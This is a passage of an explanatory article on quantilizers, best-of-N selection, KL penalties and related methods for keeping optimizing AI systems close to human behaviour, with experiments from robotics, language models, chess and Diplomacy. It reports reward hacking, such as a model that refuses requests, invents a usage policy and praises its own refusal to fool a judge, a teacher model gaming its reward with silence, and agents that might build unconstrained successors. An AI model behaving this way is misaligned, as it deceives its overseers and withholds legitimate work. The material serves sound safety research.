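The quantilizers achieved a higher true score than the maximizers in all three games. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation, but those with a higher q were hardly better than imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks, which is true of the maximizers but not of imitation in two of the three games.

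The theory also failed to predict where quantilizers would do well. Only Video Pinball met the condition for the guarantee, because trapping the ball could only lower the true score, yet quantilization worked best in Hopper. This is probably because the guarantee applies to a perfect quantilizer, and these were clones trained on limited data. Setting q = 0.01 would leave about 38 recordings to learn from in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. The Hopper program also averaged the movements that its networks predicted for each joint instead of drawing one at random, and the guarantee depends on random draws. The experiments are therefore better evidence about training on the best recordings than about the guarantee.

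### Tests on current models

AI developers already use a method similar to the quantilizer, called *best-of-N*. A program draws N actions or answers from a model, scores them and takes the one with the highest score. An action can be chosen only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability. Best-of-N therefore satisfies the same bound as a quantilizer with q equal to 1/N, though it usually gets a slightly lower proxy score. The bound still holds if the program picks randomly among the N candidates, giving those with higher scores a greater chance.

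Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested both versions on π0.5, a current model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. In 60 simulated tasks, the robot had to handle objects safely, for instance without touching a person's hand. A second program, the verifier, predicted the result of each candidate movement and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately gave the verifier one of three faults: wrong object positions, an underestimate of the arm's response to commands, or an overestimate of it.

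With a perfect verifier, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8%, and cut the share of attempts that broke a safety rule from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty verifiers, the figures improved only to 47.0% and 9.1%. In some tasks, more candidates made the results worse. When the robot had to hand over a soda and the verifier misjudged positions, safe completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75, although each setting had only ten attempts.

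More candidates also gave the verifier more chances to be wrong. In 40 of the tasks, the researchers looked for decisions in which the verifier chose a movement that it had wrongly predicted to be safe. When positions were misjudged, there were 95 such decisions with five candidates and 161 with 75. Rejecting every movement the verifier predicted to be unsafe would not have prevented any of them.

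The softened version spreads its choice over several high-scoring candidates, so one inflated score matters less. The table shows its results with 75 candidates, at the setting that Khattar and colleagues highlight for each fault.

| Fault in the verifier | Safe completion, best candidate | Safe completion, softened choice | Rule broken, best candidate | Rule broken, softened choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
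| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Positions misjudged | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

These gains are modest, and chance could explain a difference of four percentage points because each figure comes from 600 attempts. Picking the best of four settings also makes the softened choice look better than it would in practice, and no single setting was best for every fault.

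The experiment supports the idea behind quantilizers, that choosing less sharply helps when the score is faulty. It can't test the 1/q bound, because π0.5 already broke a rule in 10.3% of its attempts. Multiplying that rate by 75 gives more than 100%, so any result would satisfy the bound. Testing it would require harms much rarer than one in 75 and enough attempts to observe them.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which a small model called Pythia generated 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers selected answers using imperfect scoring models, then judged the results with another scoring model whose scores were treated as the true ones. Where the imperfect scores misled the selection, best-of-N did best at a certain number of answers and got worse beyond it. Softened selection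 could reach the same peak without the decline, but only at a well-chosen setting. Finding that setting probably requires some knowledge of the true scores, which designers lack.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the score of any answer whose score is uncertain, then choosing the highest-scoring answer as usual. This could remove falsely high scores, whereas a quantilizer only reduces the chance of choosing the answers that have them. But the method has no equivalent of the quantilizer's 1/q bound, because the system can again choose the same action every time.

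### When the guarantee fails

A quantilizer's expected harm can be at most 1/q times that of people, but this bound offers little protection if the harm has no upper limit. Suppose people cause a disaster costing $1 billion in one decision out of a million. Their expected harm is $1,000 per decision, and a 0.01-quantilizer's could be as high as $100,000. If a rare action could do unlimited damage, the expected harm might be unacceptable even at q = 1, and any lower q could multiply it.

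The guarantee is also weak against errors that many demonstrators share, since quantilizers protect best against harmful actions that are rare. If 30% of doctors prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic for a certain complaint, and the proxy objective is patient satisfaction, which is highest when the doctor prescribes something, a 0.3-quantilizer would prescribe the antibiotic every time. A chess model with a low temperature can likewise fall for a popular trap every time, but a quantilizer can consistently repeat even a minority error if the proxy objective rewards it.

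A third problem is that designers usually have only a model of the base distribution, and the bound applies to the model's probabilities. If people take a dangerous action once in a million decisions but the model gives it a probability of one in 10,000, a 0.01-quantilizer could take it once in 100. Such small probabilities are hard to check. To be 95% confident that people cause a catastrophe in fewer than one decision in a million, we would need to observe about three million decisions without one. Using the pessimistic imitator of Cohen and colleagues as the base distribution would avoid some of these errors, but nobody can run it yet.

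A base distribution can also be accurate but contain too few good options. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer. If its designers measured success by cancer rates, a maximizer might cause some other fatal disease that kills people first. A quantilizer probably wouldn't, because hardly any human researcher would propose this. But plans that would cure cancer are also rare among human proposals. If one plan in a billion would work, q has to be around one in a billion for the quantilizer to find it reliably. The bound then doesn't limit how likely the quantilizer is to choose a harmful plan that people would propose more often than that. The system might also have to draw and score billions of plans to find one that works.

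### Cutting off the top, and other replies

Since the most dangerous actions may be the ones with suspiciously high scores, an obvious proposal is to discard those too. Alex Altair asked on LessWrong in 2023 why quantilizers don't do this. For instance, a system could draw from actions between the 90th and 99th percentiles. In the example of the faulty program, this system would always repair the whole fault, because the actions that delete the tests are exactly the top 1%. A 0.1-quantilizer would delete the tests 10% of the time.

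But the designers have to know how common the bad actions are. If 3% of programmers deleted the failing tests, the band from the 90th to the 99th percentile would still include two-thirds of that 3%, and the system would cheat 22% of the time, only a little less than the 30% for an ordinary 0.1-quantilizer. If the top 1% were unusually good repairs, the cut would discard them without preventing any cheating.

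Taylor's optimality result explains why the standard design keeps the top-scoring actions. If a harmful action could be anywhere in the ranking, cutting off the top lowers the expected score and slightly weakens the guarantee, because drawing from 9% of human behaviour instead of 10% raises the limit on the action's probability from 10 times its base probability to about 11. Cutting makes sense when designers have reason to believe the proxy objective gets rapidly less reliable at high scores, which is roughly what extremal Goodhart predicts, though they would still have to guess where to cut.

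Choosing q is a similar problem. Demski and Garrabrant call quantilization risky because lowering q seems to improve performance but raises the risk until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the example, the quantilizer looks best at q = 0.1, and at q = 0.01 it only cheats. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, offer some theoretical support for stopping partway. They proved that, under certain conditions, a highly capable system with a fixed goal defined by outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers provide an impractical amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and a system with the right limit on its capabilities is both safe and valuable. The proof does not specify which q would provide that limit.

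*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that quantilizers would perform significantly worse because they restrict all of a system's planning and actions, even where no restriction is necessary. It argues that the safety benefit would probably not justify this loss. This seems right for tasks that require much better plans than people make, but it is less convincing for routine work, where the best tenth of what people do may be good enough. LessWrong's index describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

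Researchers also disagree about whether a quantilizer would remain a quantilizer. An agent that only seeks a good enough result might build a maximizer to do the task. MIRI replies that a quantilizer can avoid this if the base distribution makes such delegation very unlikely. Demski and Garrabrant object that a quantilizer has no reason to keep the same method when it improves itself or builds new agents. The answer probably depends on whose behaviour the base distribution describes. Nurses and drivers hardly ever write optimization programs, but software engineers routinely do, and a quantilizer based on them could write such programs up to 1/q times as often.

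## Penalizing distance from human behaviour

Designers who want a system to outperform people but still act much like them can also penalize it for departing from human behaviour. Developers of language models have used such penalties for years, and the method has worked very well in games. But a limit on average distance is much less effective than a quantilizer at keeping disasters rare, and a system that stays close to a learned model of people can still do things that no person would.

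### Measuring distance in nats

Researchers usually measure how far one policy departs from another by the *KL divergence*, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. If a system takes action a with probability P(a), and the base distribution gives that action a probability of B(a), then:

KL divergence = sum of P(a) × ln(P(a) / B(a)) over all actions

The result is in nats and is zero if the two policies are identical. In the earlier example of the faulty program, people delete the failing tests 1% of the time and repair the whole fault 24% of the time, while a 0.1-quantilizer deletes the tests 10% of the time and repairs the whole fault 90% of the time. Its KL divergence from people is 0.1 × ln(10) + 0.9 × ln(3.75), or about 1.4 nats.

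The measure is asymmetric. If the system ever takes an action that has zero probability under the base distribution, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit excludes that action. But if the system stops doing something that people often do, such as giving up, that adds little to the divergence. The divergences at each step add up over a run. A program that writes 200 words at an average of 0.05 nats per word ends up 10 nats from its base distribution.

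### The penalty in language-model training

Many language models learn from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model then trains to get high scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a model trained only to maximize these scores may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore typically maximize a combined objective:

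average score − β × KL divergence from a reference model

The reference is often an earlier version of the same language model, trained only to imitate example answers. The weight β sets the penalty for each nat of divergence from the reference.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the policy that maximizes this objective:

new probability = base probability × e^(score/β) / (sum of the same product over all actions)

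The table applies the formula to the faulty program, with the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Action | Score | People | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the failing tests | 1.00 | 1% | 2% | 6% | 86% |
| Repair the whole fault | 0.95 | 24% | 37% | 90% | 14% |
| Repair part of it | 0.60 | 35% | 38% | 4% | 0% |
| Give up | 0 | 40% | 24% | 0% | 0% |

As β falls, the system moves away from human behaviour and toward maximizing the score. This policy depends on how much the actions' scores differ, whereas a quantilizer uses only their ranking. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, no action can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it is in human behaviour. That factor is about 2.7 when β is 1, about 22,000 when β is 0.1, and about 10^43 when β is 0.01. If scores have no upper limit, the factor has no upper limit either.

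### Why 4.6 nats can allow a disaster

Designers can also set a fixed limit on the divergence, called a *KL budget*, instead of penalizing each nat. This limit is much weaker than a quantilizer's guarantee, although the two sound similar.

Under the 1/q bound, a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely as people to take any given action. If people cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 10,000. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so the quantilizer's KL divergence from people is at most ln(100), or about 4.6 nats.

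Now suppose that a system has a budget of 4.6 nats and no other restriction. It takes the disastrous action with probability x and otherwise behaves as people do. Its KL divergence from people is:

x × ln(x / 0.000001) + (1 − x) × ln((1 − x) / 0.999999)

When x is 0.38, the first part is 4.88 and the second is −0.30, for a total of 4.58 nats. The system can therefore stay within its budget while causing the disaster in about 38% of decisions, which is 3,800 times the quantilizer's maximum.

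The budget allows so much because it limits an average of logarithms. Taking a one-in-a-million action every time uses only 13.8 nats, so taking it a third of the time uses roughly a third of that. Making the disaster rarer among people hardly helps. If people cause it once in a billion decisions, a budget of 4.6 nats still allows the system to cause it about 25% of the time. Holding the one-in-a-million disaster to one in 10,000 would require a budget of about 0.0004 nats, which leaves almost no room to improve on people.

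An optimizer has a reason to use its budget this way only if the disastrous action scores highly. If the proxy objective is sound, the optimizer will use the budget to do better work. Designers introduced the budget for cases where the proxy objective rewards the disaster, but those are the cases where it offers the least protection.

### Stronger play that still looks human

In games, where the score is what the designers want, staying close to human play has clearly worked. *Modeling Strong and Human-like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* added a search to the Maia networks and to a network that imitates professional Go players. The search balances how well a move seems to turn out against how likely the imitating network predicts a person would be to play it. This is approximately the same as maximizing the result minus a KL penalty. The researchers varied the penalty's strength and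 measured how many human moves the program matched.

| Players | Imitator alone | Search, best penalty | Search, weakest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

With a suitable penalty, the search also won more than 85% of its games against the imitator alone. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made Maia worse at predicting people, but they used the settings of an ordinary engine, which give human habits less weight. The benefit is largest for strong players, probably because they plan further ahead. The programs didn't play against people, so the experiment doesn't show how strong they are compared with the players they imitate.

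The researchers also tried the method on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. It is hard to win without cooperating, but in the version the researchers used, players can't talk. Their program simulates a turn repeatedly, shifting towards orders that work well against what the other players might do, with a penalty for departing from what a model that imitates human players would do. Each player's score is a share of the total, so the average among seven players is 14.3%.

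With a fairly strong penalty, the program predicted human orders as accurately as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as high. With a penalty a hundredth as strong, it scored about 5% higher than a search with no penalty and still predicted human orders more accurately. In games among eight different programs, the version with the weaker penalty scored 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the best search without a penalty and 7.9% for the imitator.

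A program that plays well with copies of itself may do badly with people because it has learned conventions they don't share. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the penalty to prevent this while training its program, Diplodocus, against itself. The researchers then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people and four programs, each of which played 50 games. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program.

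| Program | Average score | Elo rating | Rank of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger penalty | 27% | 181 | 1 |
| Diplodocus, weaker penalty | 26% | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot, trained to beat a human imitator | 23% | 119 | 6 |
| DORA, trained only against itself | 13% | −20 | 32 |

The ranks include only players with at least five games, and the ratings are on a scale where 0 is about average. Each average score has a standard error of three or four percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore say that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. But three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all three picked a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

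When Diplodocus simulates a turn, it assumes that players vary in how closely they follow human habits, so it uses a range of penalties for departing from those habits. After the first turn of the game, it chooses its own orders with the weakest penalty in that range. Much of its success comes from predicting human behaviour and responding well to it, so its own play may be considerably less human than the play it predicts.

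Cicero, a later program, combined this kind of planning with a language model that negotiates in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* reports that in 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once. Meta, which built Cicero, says it faced 82 people and sent an average of 130 messages per game. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), it won 20 of 24 games against people who knew they were facing a bot. Copies of Cicero filled the places not taken by people, about four of the seven in each game, so it would have won around 14 games even if it had been no better than the people.

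### Penalties on imperfect scores

Language models usually train on a proxy objective, and training too hard on it can make the model worse, a problem researchers call *reward over-optimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2023 by using one reward model as the true objective and training another to imitate its judgments. As a language model moved away from its starting point, its true score rose and then fell, roughly along an upside-down parabola, while its proxy score kept rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows this down, but each round brings a smaller gain.

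A KL penalty is supposed to stop the model before its true score falls. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared training small language models with and without this penalty. It also tested *gradient regularization*, which steers training away from solutions where a slight change to the model would greatly change its score. The researchers suspected that high scores at such solutions often come from errors in the proxy objective.

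| Task and model size | Source of the score | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, 3 billion parameters | Reward model | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| School mathematics, 1.5 billion | Small language model | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| School mathematics, 1.5 billion | Fixed rules | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| School mathematics, 0.5 billion | Fixed rules | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

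The first row shows how often another language model rated the answer above a reference answer, and the others show the share of correct answers. The penalty made the greatest difference when a small language model scored the answers. Without it, models learned to get undeserved high scores by adding extra brackets and formatting tags, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up far below the 37.5% it had scored before training. Fixed rules for checking answers were harder to exploit, and with them the penalty either had no effect or limited the model's improvement.

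This explains why several developers have dropped the penalty when training models on problems with checkable answers, as Ackermann and colleagues note. Gradient regularization did better in every row, but it doesn't keep a model close to human behaviour. It relies on the proxy objective being wrong mainly at sharp peaks, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could make matters worse if the objective were wrong over a broad, flat region.

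Other studies have also found that the penalty can do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which training was already making a model cheat less. A strong KL penalty cancelled this improvement and cut the model's accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it pulled the model back towards its original mixture of honest and dishonest solutions. The penalty helps only if that mixture is better than the one training would produce without it.

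Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained language models to score well with an automated judge. They found that adding a KL penalty didn't improve the models' performance, and left it out of the main experiments. When the judge reasoned before giving a score, one model learned to refuse the request, make up a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then praise its own refusal. On a test of creative writing, a different and much larger judge preferred these refusals to another model's answers about 90% of the time. Hardly any human writer would answer that way, so keeping the model close to human behaviour ought to prevent it. However, the experiment doesn't show whether a strong enough penalty would have done so.

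*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge". The penalty limits the damage a faulty objective can do but doesn't fix the objective, so the model still moves in the wrong direction, though not as far. The paper recommends correcting the objective instead. That seems right when designers know something about its errors, but the argument for staying close to human behaviour is that designers often lack this knowledge.

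### When small distances allow huge errors

Even a very tight KL limit doesn't protect against some kinds of error. A quantity has a *heavy tail* if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Stock market returns have heavy tails, unlike human heights. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. It proves that if the proxy score has a heavy tail under the base model, some policies get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to that model. If the heavy tail comes from the error and the true value has a light tail, such a policy can be no better in reality than the base model.

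Suppose the base model makes an error larger than x with probability 1/x³. A system could choose answers with errors above some threshold slightly more often and otherwise behave like the base model.

| Threshold | Base model exceeds it | System exceeds it | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Once in a million | 10% of the time | 15 | 1.06 nats |
| 10,000 | Once in 10^12 | 0.1% of the time | 15 | 0.02 nats |
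| 1,000,000 | Once in 10^18 | 0.001% of the time | 15 | 0.0003 nats |

The average score rises by the same amount in each row, because the larger size of the errors offsets their rarity. But the distance from human behaviour, measured in nats, falls towards zero. Tightening the limit would only lead the system to choose errors that are rarer and more extreme.

This trick doesn't work with light-tailed errors, and a small KL divergence then allows only a small rise in score. Kwa and colleagues also proved the more hopeful result that weakening the penalty makes the true value rise without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is itself light-tailed but has no upper limit.

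They proved similar results for a system that picks at random among all answers that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors have heavy enough tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of the base model, because nearly all the answers above the threshold are there because of errors in their scores. A quantilizer with a very low q could therefore be useless for such a task, although the 1/q bound would still limit its expected harm.

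Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails. The scores of tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts mostly looked light-tailed. The researchers also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Giving the best of these as 1% of answers would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so rare, enormous errors could still exist.

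The theorem shows only that bad policies exist within the limit, and training may not find them. Designers can also remove the problem by capping the score, although this causes trouble if the true value has a heavy tail. For instance, a capped score would rate a trading program's huge profit no higher than one that just reaches the cap. Gao and colleagues found over-optimization even though reward models appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think this is because the errors aren't independent of the true value, since the features that fool a reward model may also make an answer worse.

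### Staying close to a model of people

In practice, the base distribution is a learned model of people, so designers can measure a system's distance only from that model. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2024 that a system can be close to such a model without being close to the people themselves.

Suppose people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The model is still an excellent imitator, with a KL divergence of only 0.001 nats in the direction that imitation training minimizes. But an optimizer allowed to diverge from the model by up to 4.6 nats can take the action about 75% of the time. The optimizer's divergence from real people is then infinite, because they never take that action.

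A model that has to predict people in unfamiliar situations will make many such errors, since it doesn't know enough to rule things out. Cohen and colleagues analysed this for an idealized learner that considers every computable model of the person. Each model has a starting weight of 2^(−length), where the length is the number of bits in its program, so simpler models count for more. The learner predicts with a weighted average of all the models that fit the person's past behaviour. The proof goes roughly as follows:

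1. Pick an event that is simple to describe and has never happened.
2. Take any model of the person and write a variant. The variant behaves identically until the event happens, and from then on does whatever gets a nearly maximal score.
3. The variant fits the recorded behaviour just as well as the original, because the event isn't in the records.
4. If the variant's program is Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.

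Every model has such a variant, so a share of at least 2^(−Δ) of the learner's total weight predicts that the person will start maximizing the score once the event happens. A system that really does this never makes any sequence of actions more than 2^Δ times as likely as the learner does. Its KL divergence is therefore at most Δ bits, where a bit is 0.69 nats. In symbols, if π is the system's policy and ξ is the learned model:

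KL(π‖ξ) in bits ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

Here K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x. U is the objective, E is the event, and v is the score the system aims for, which can be anything below the maximum. In K(vξ), v is multiplied by ξ, the probability that the learner gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for the search. If these terms added up to 30 bits, a budget of 21 nats for the system's whole lifetime would let it behave like a person until the event and then maximize its score forever. People might never behave like that, but nothing in their records rules it out.

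The formula doesn't include the amount of training data. More data helps only because more kinds of event have already happened, so the simplest unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event in the past month of someone's life with the simplest new event in their second month of life. They proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The safe budget would therefore eventually grow more slowly than even the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data, which is only about 4 for 10^24 records. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

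Replacing KL divergence with another measure may not help. Cohen and colleagues examined total variation distance, which adds up the differences between probabilities instead of comparing their ratios. With a limit on this distance, only the highest-scoring actions become more likely, even if the model of human behaviour is perfect.

### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same problem in a real language model, Mixtral, whose base version was trained only to predict text. They had it write conversations between a teacher and a student. A program that started from Mixtral's predictions then learned to write the teacher's lines, while Mixtral continued to write the student's. Another model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the program received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, which are words or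 pieces of words.

Each program had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. Cohen and colleagues trained three programs with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, but discarded one of the 10-nat programs because it had not learned to score well.

With 20 nats, the program learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the rating model treated as neutral and scored at 0.5. Silence uses very few tokens, so the program could collect this half point many times before the conversation ended. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it couldn't do this consistently, but it used nearly all of them to move the conversation towards silence and partly succeeded.

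Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the transcript showed a teacher repeatedly saying nothing, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so further silent turns added little divergence. With a budget of 10 nats, silent turns were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and with 20 nats they were more frequent, even though the same budget covered more tokens. Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should watch the total divergence over a conversation, not the average per token.

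They also had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, compare transcripts, and it preferred Mixtral's ordinary teacher to the 10-nat program 85% of the time and to the 20-nat program 89% of the time. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 human-written conversations would have a teacher who kept answering a student with silence. Since e^10 is about 22,000, they inferred that the program was more than 10 nats away from human writing while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure how often silent teachers occur in the data.

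The experiment supports the theory's claim that an optimizer can, with little penalty, turn an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It didn't confirm that the highest-scoring policies are simple because they are optimal, as the proof requires. Silence is simple whether or not it is optimal, and it happened to score well here. The program also didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and Cohen and colleagues didn't vary the amount of training data. They acknowledge that both Mixtral and their training method were too weak to show the full failure that the theorem describes.

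### Using a pessimistic imitator as the base

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the distance from the pessimistic imitator instead, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Lower base probabilities make the KL divergence larger, so for any policy π:

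KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖person)

A system within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person. If the person would never take some action, the imitator gives it zero probability, and so must any system kept within a finite distance of the imitator. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing the rule "Don't do anything I would never do" with "Don't do anything I might never do".

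The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, so a system that always acts uses up part of the budget before it improves on anything. In the earlier driver example, they added up to 80%, so such a system would be at least −ln(0.8), or 0.22 nats, from the imitator. If they added up to only 1%, it would be at least 4.6 nats away. The system therefore has to be able to ask a person instead of acting, as the imitator does.

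If someone found a practical way to build the imitator, it would fix the errors in the base distribution, but the KL budget would still be weak. A budget of 4.6 nats from a perfect model of people still allows the probability of a disaster to rise from one in a million to 38%. The guarantee is strong only for actions that the demonstrators would never take, and there are few actions that people are certain never to take.

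### Making an optimizer afraid of novelty

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) takes another approach. Its agent maximizes its score most of the time but hands control to a trusted mentor, either a person or another AI system, in new situations. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. Once the agent is used to good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose.

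At each step, the agent predicts the average of its future rewards. If this is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. Suppose L is 999 and the agent believes there is a 0.2% chance that all its future rewards will be −999. The average can then be at most 1 − 1,000 × 0.002, or −1, so the mentor takes over. To learn from the mentor, the agent also lets it act at random times. The probability of this falls from 100% at the first step to 1% at the millionth.

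The safety proof relies on the same kind of possibility that defeats a KL limit. The agent can't rule out that some simple, unprecedented event will change everything. A system under a KL penalty can use this as permission to start maximizing its score, but for the Golden Handcuffs agent it is a reason to expect a reward of −L. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent's optimizing part will never be the first to cause an event E if:

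L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

Here C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. This protection weakens if a mentor causes the event first, and weakens further each time the event happens again.

They also proved that the agent learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor. The number of steps on which it does noticeably worse grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps, so such steps make up a shrinking share of the total. The agent can outperform its mentors, but only in ways that don't involve simple new events.

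Raising L strengthens one of these guarantees and weakens the other. Every extra bit needed to describe an event doubles the L required to prevent it. An event that takes 20 bits to describe needs an L of at least a million, even if C is zero. But the limit on how far the agent falls behind its mentors grows with L², and for an L of a million, it is too loose to be useful until the agent has taken more than 10^36 steps. The agent might do much better than this in practice, but it isn't computable, so nobody can run it to check. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that existing machine-learning methods might approximate it.

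Harmful events such as deceiving a supervisor may also be hard to define in a short program, and the proof's guarantee is weakest for such events. The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it would avoid a simple new cure as well as a simple new disaster unless a mentor tried it first. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints. A mentor could then take control of the original agent and still be unable to stop the new one.

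## Imitating human errors in language and everyday decisions

Quantilizers, KL penalties and pure imitation all need an accurate model of what people do, and the most accurate ones so far are of people playing games. Human chess play is unusually easy to model because each player has a rating, the rules limit each choice to a few dozen moves, and an engine can grade every move. Most other activities lack at least one of these features.

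Suppose someone can choose between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,500. The gamble is worth $1,250 on average, but people usually take the sure money in choices like this. Someone who can't afford to leave with nothing has a good reason to take it, and no engine can determine whether that choice is a mistake. A model can still learn to copy the choice, but researchers must define an error before they can count the model's errors.

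It isn't always clear what caused a wrong answer in arithmetic. A pupil who writes 52 − 38 = 26 may have made a slip, or may always subtract the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. A pupil with that habit will also write 71 − 46 = 35, but will get 58 − 32 right. Education researchers call this kind of systematic error a *misconception*.

| | Chess | Psychology experiments | School mathematics | Opinion surveys |
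|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill label | Elo rating | Usually none | Grades or test scores | None |
| Fixed set of choices | Legal moves | Usually | Only in multiple-choice tests | Usually |
| Way to grade errors | Engine | In some tasks | Answer key, but causes are hidden | None |

### Centaur and the psychology experiments

Psychology experiments are a natural place to start because many limit people to a few responses, such as pressing one of two keys. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, gathered 160 experiments into Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They rewrote each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw and chose, and any feedback. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices, and named the result Centaur.

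The researchers trained Centaur with the same kind of loss as Maia, applied only to the parts of the text that record the person's choices. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the other 10%, as well as on experiments that weren't in the training data.

| Test | Centaur's loss | Llama's loss | Specialized model's loss |
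|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Known task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A model that always gave the person's choice a probability of 64% would have a loss of 0.44, and one that always gave it 56% would have a loss of 0.58. The second test replaced the spaceship in a treasure hunt with a magic carpet. The last test used questions based on the American law school entrance exam, and The New York Times (2025) reported that Centaur tended to fail on the ones people found hard.

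The specialized models are formulas that psychologists developed for particular kinds of task, and Centaur beat them in all but one of the known experiments. But Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this kind of test puts the specialized models at a disadvantage, because researchers normally fit them to each participant separately. The comparison with Llama is fairer because both models received the same text, including the participant's earlier choices, so the difference between them measures what training on human choices adds to prompting. This training improved the predictions in every experiment.

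### Whether Centaur pays attention to the task

A person who has pressed the J key five times in a row may well press it again, whatever the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns, and that it could beat specialized models even when the text contained no task.

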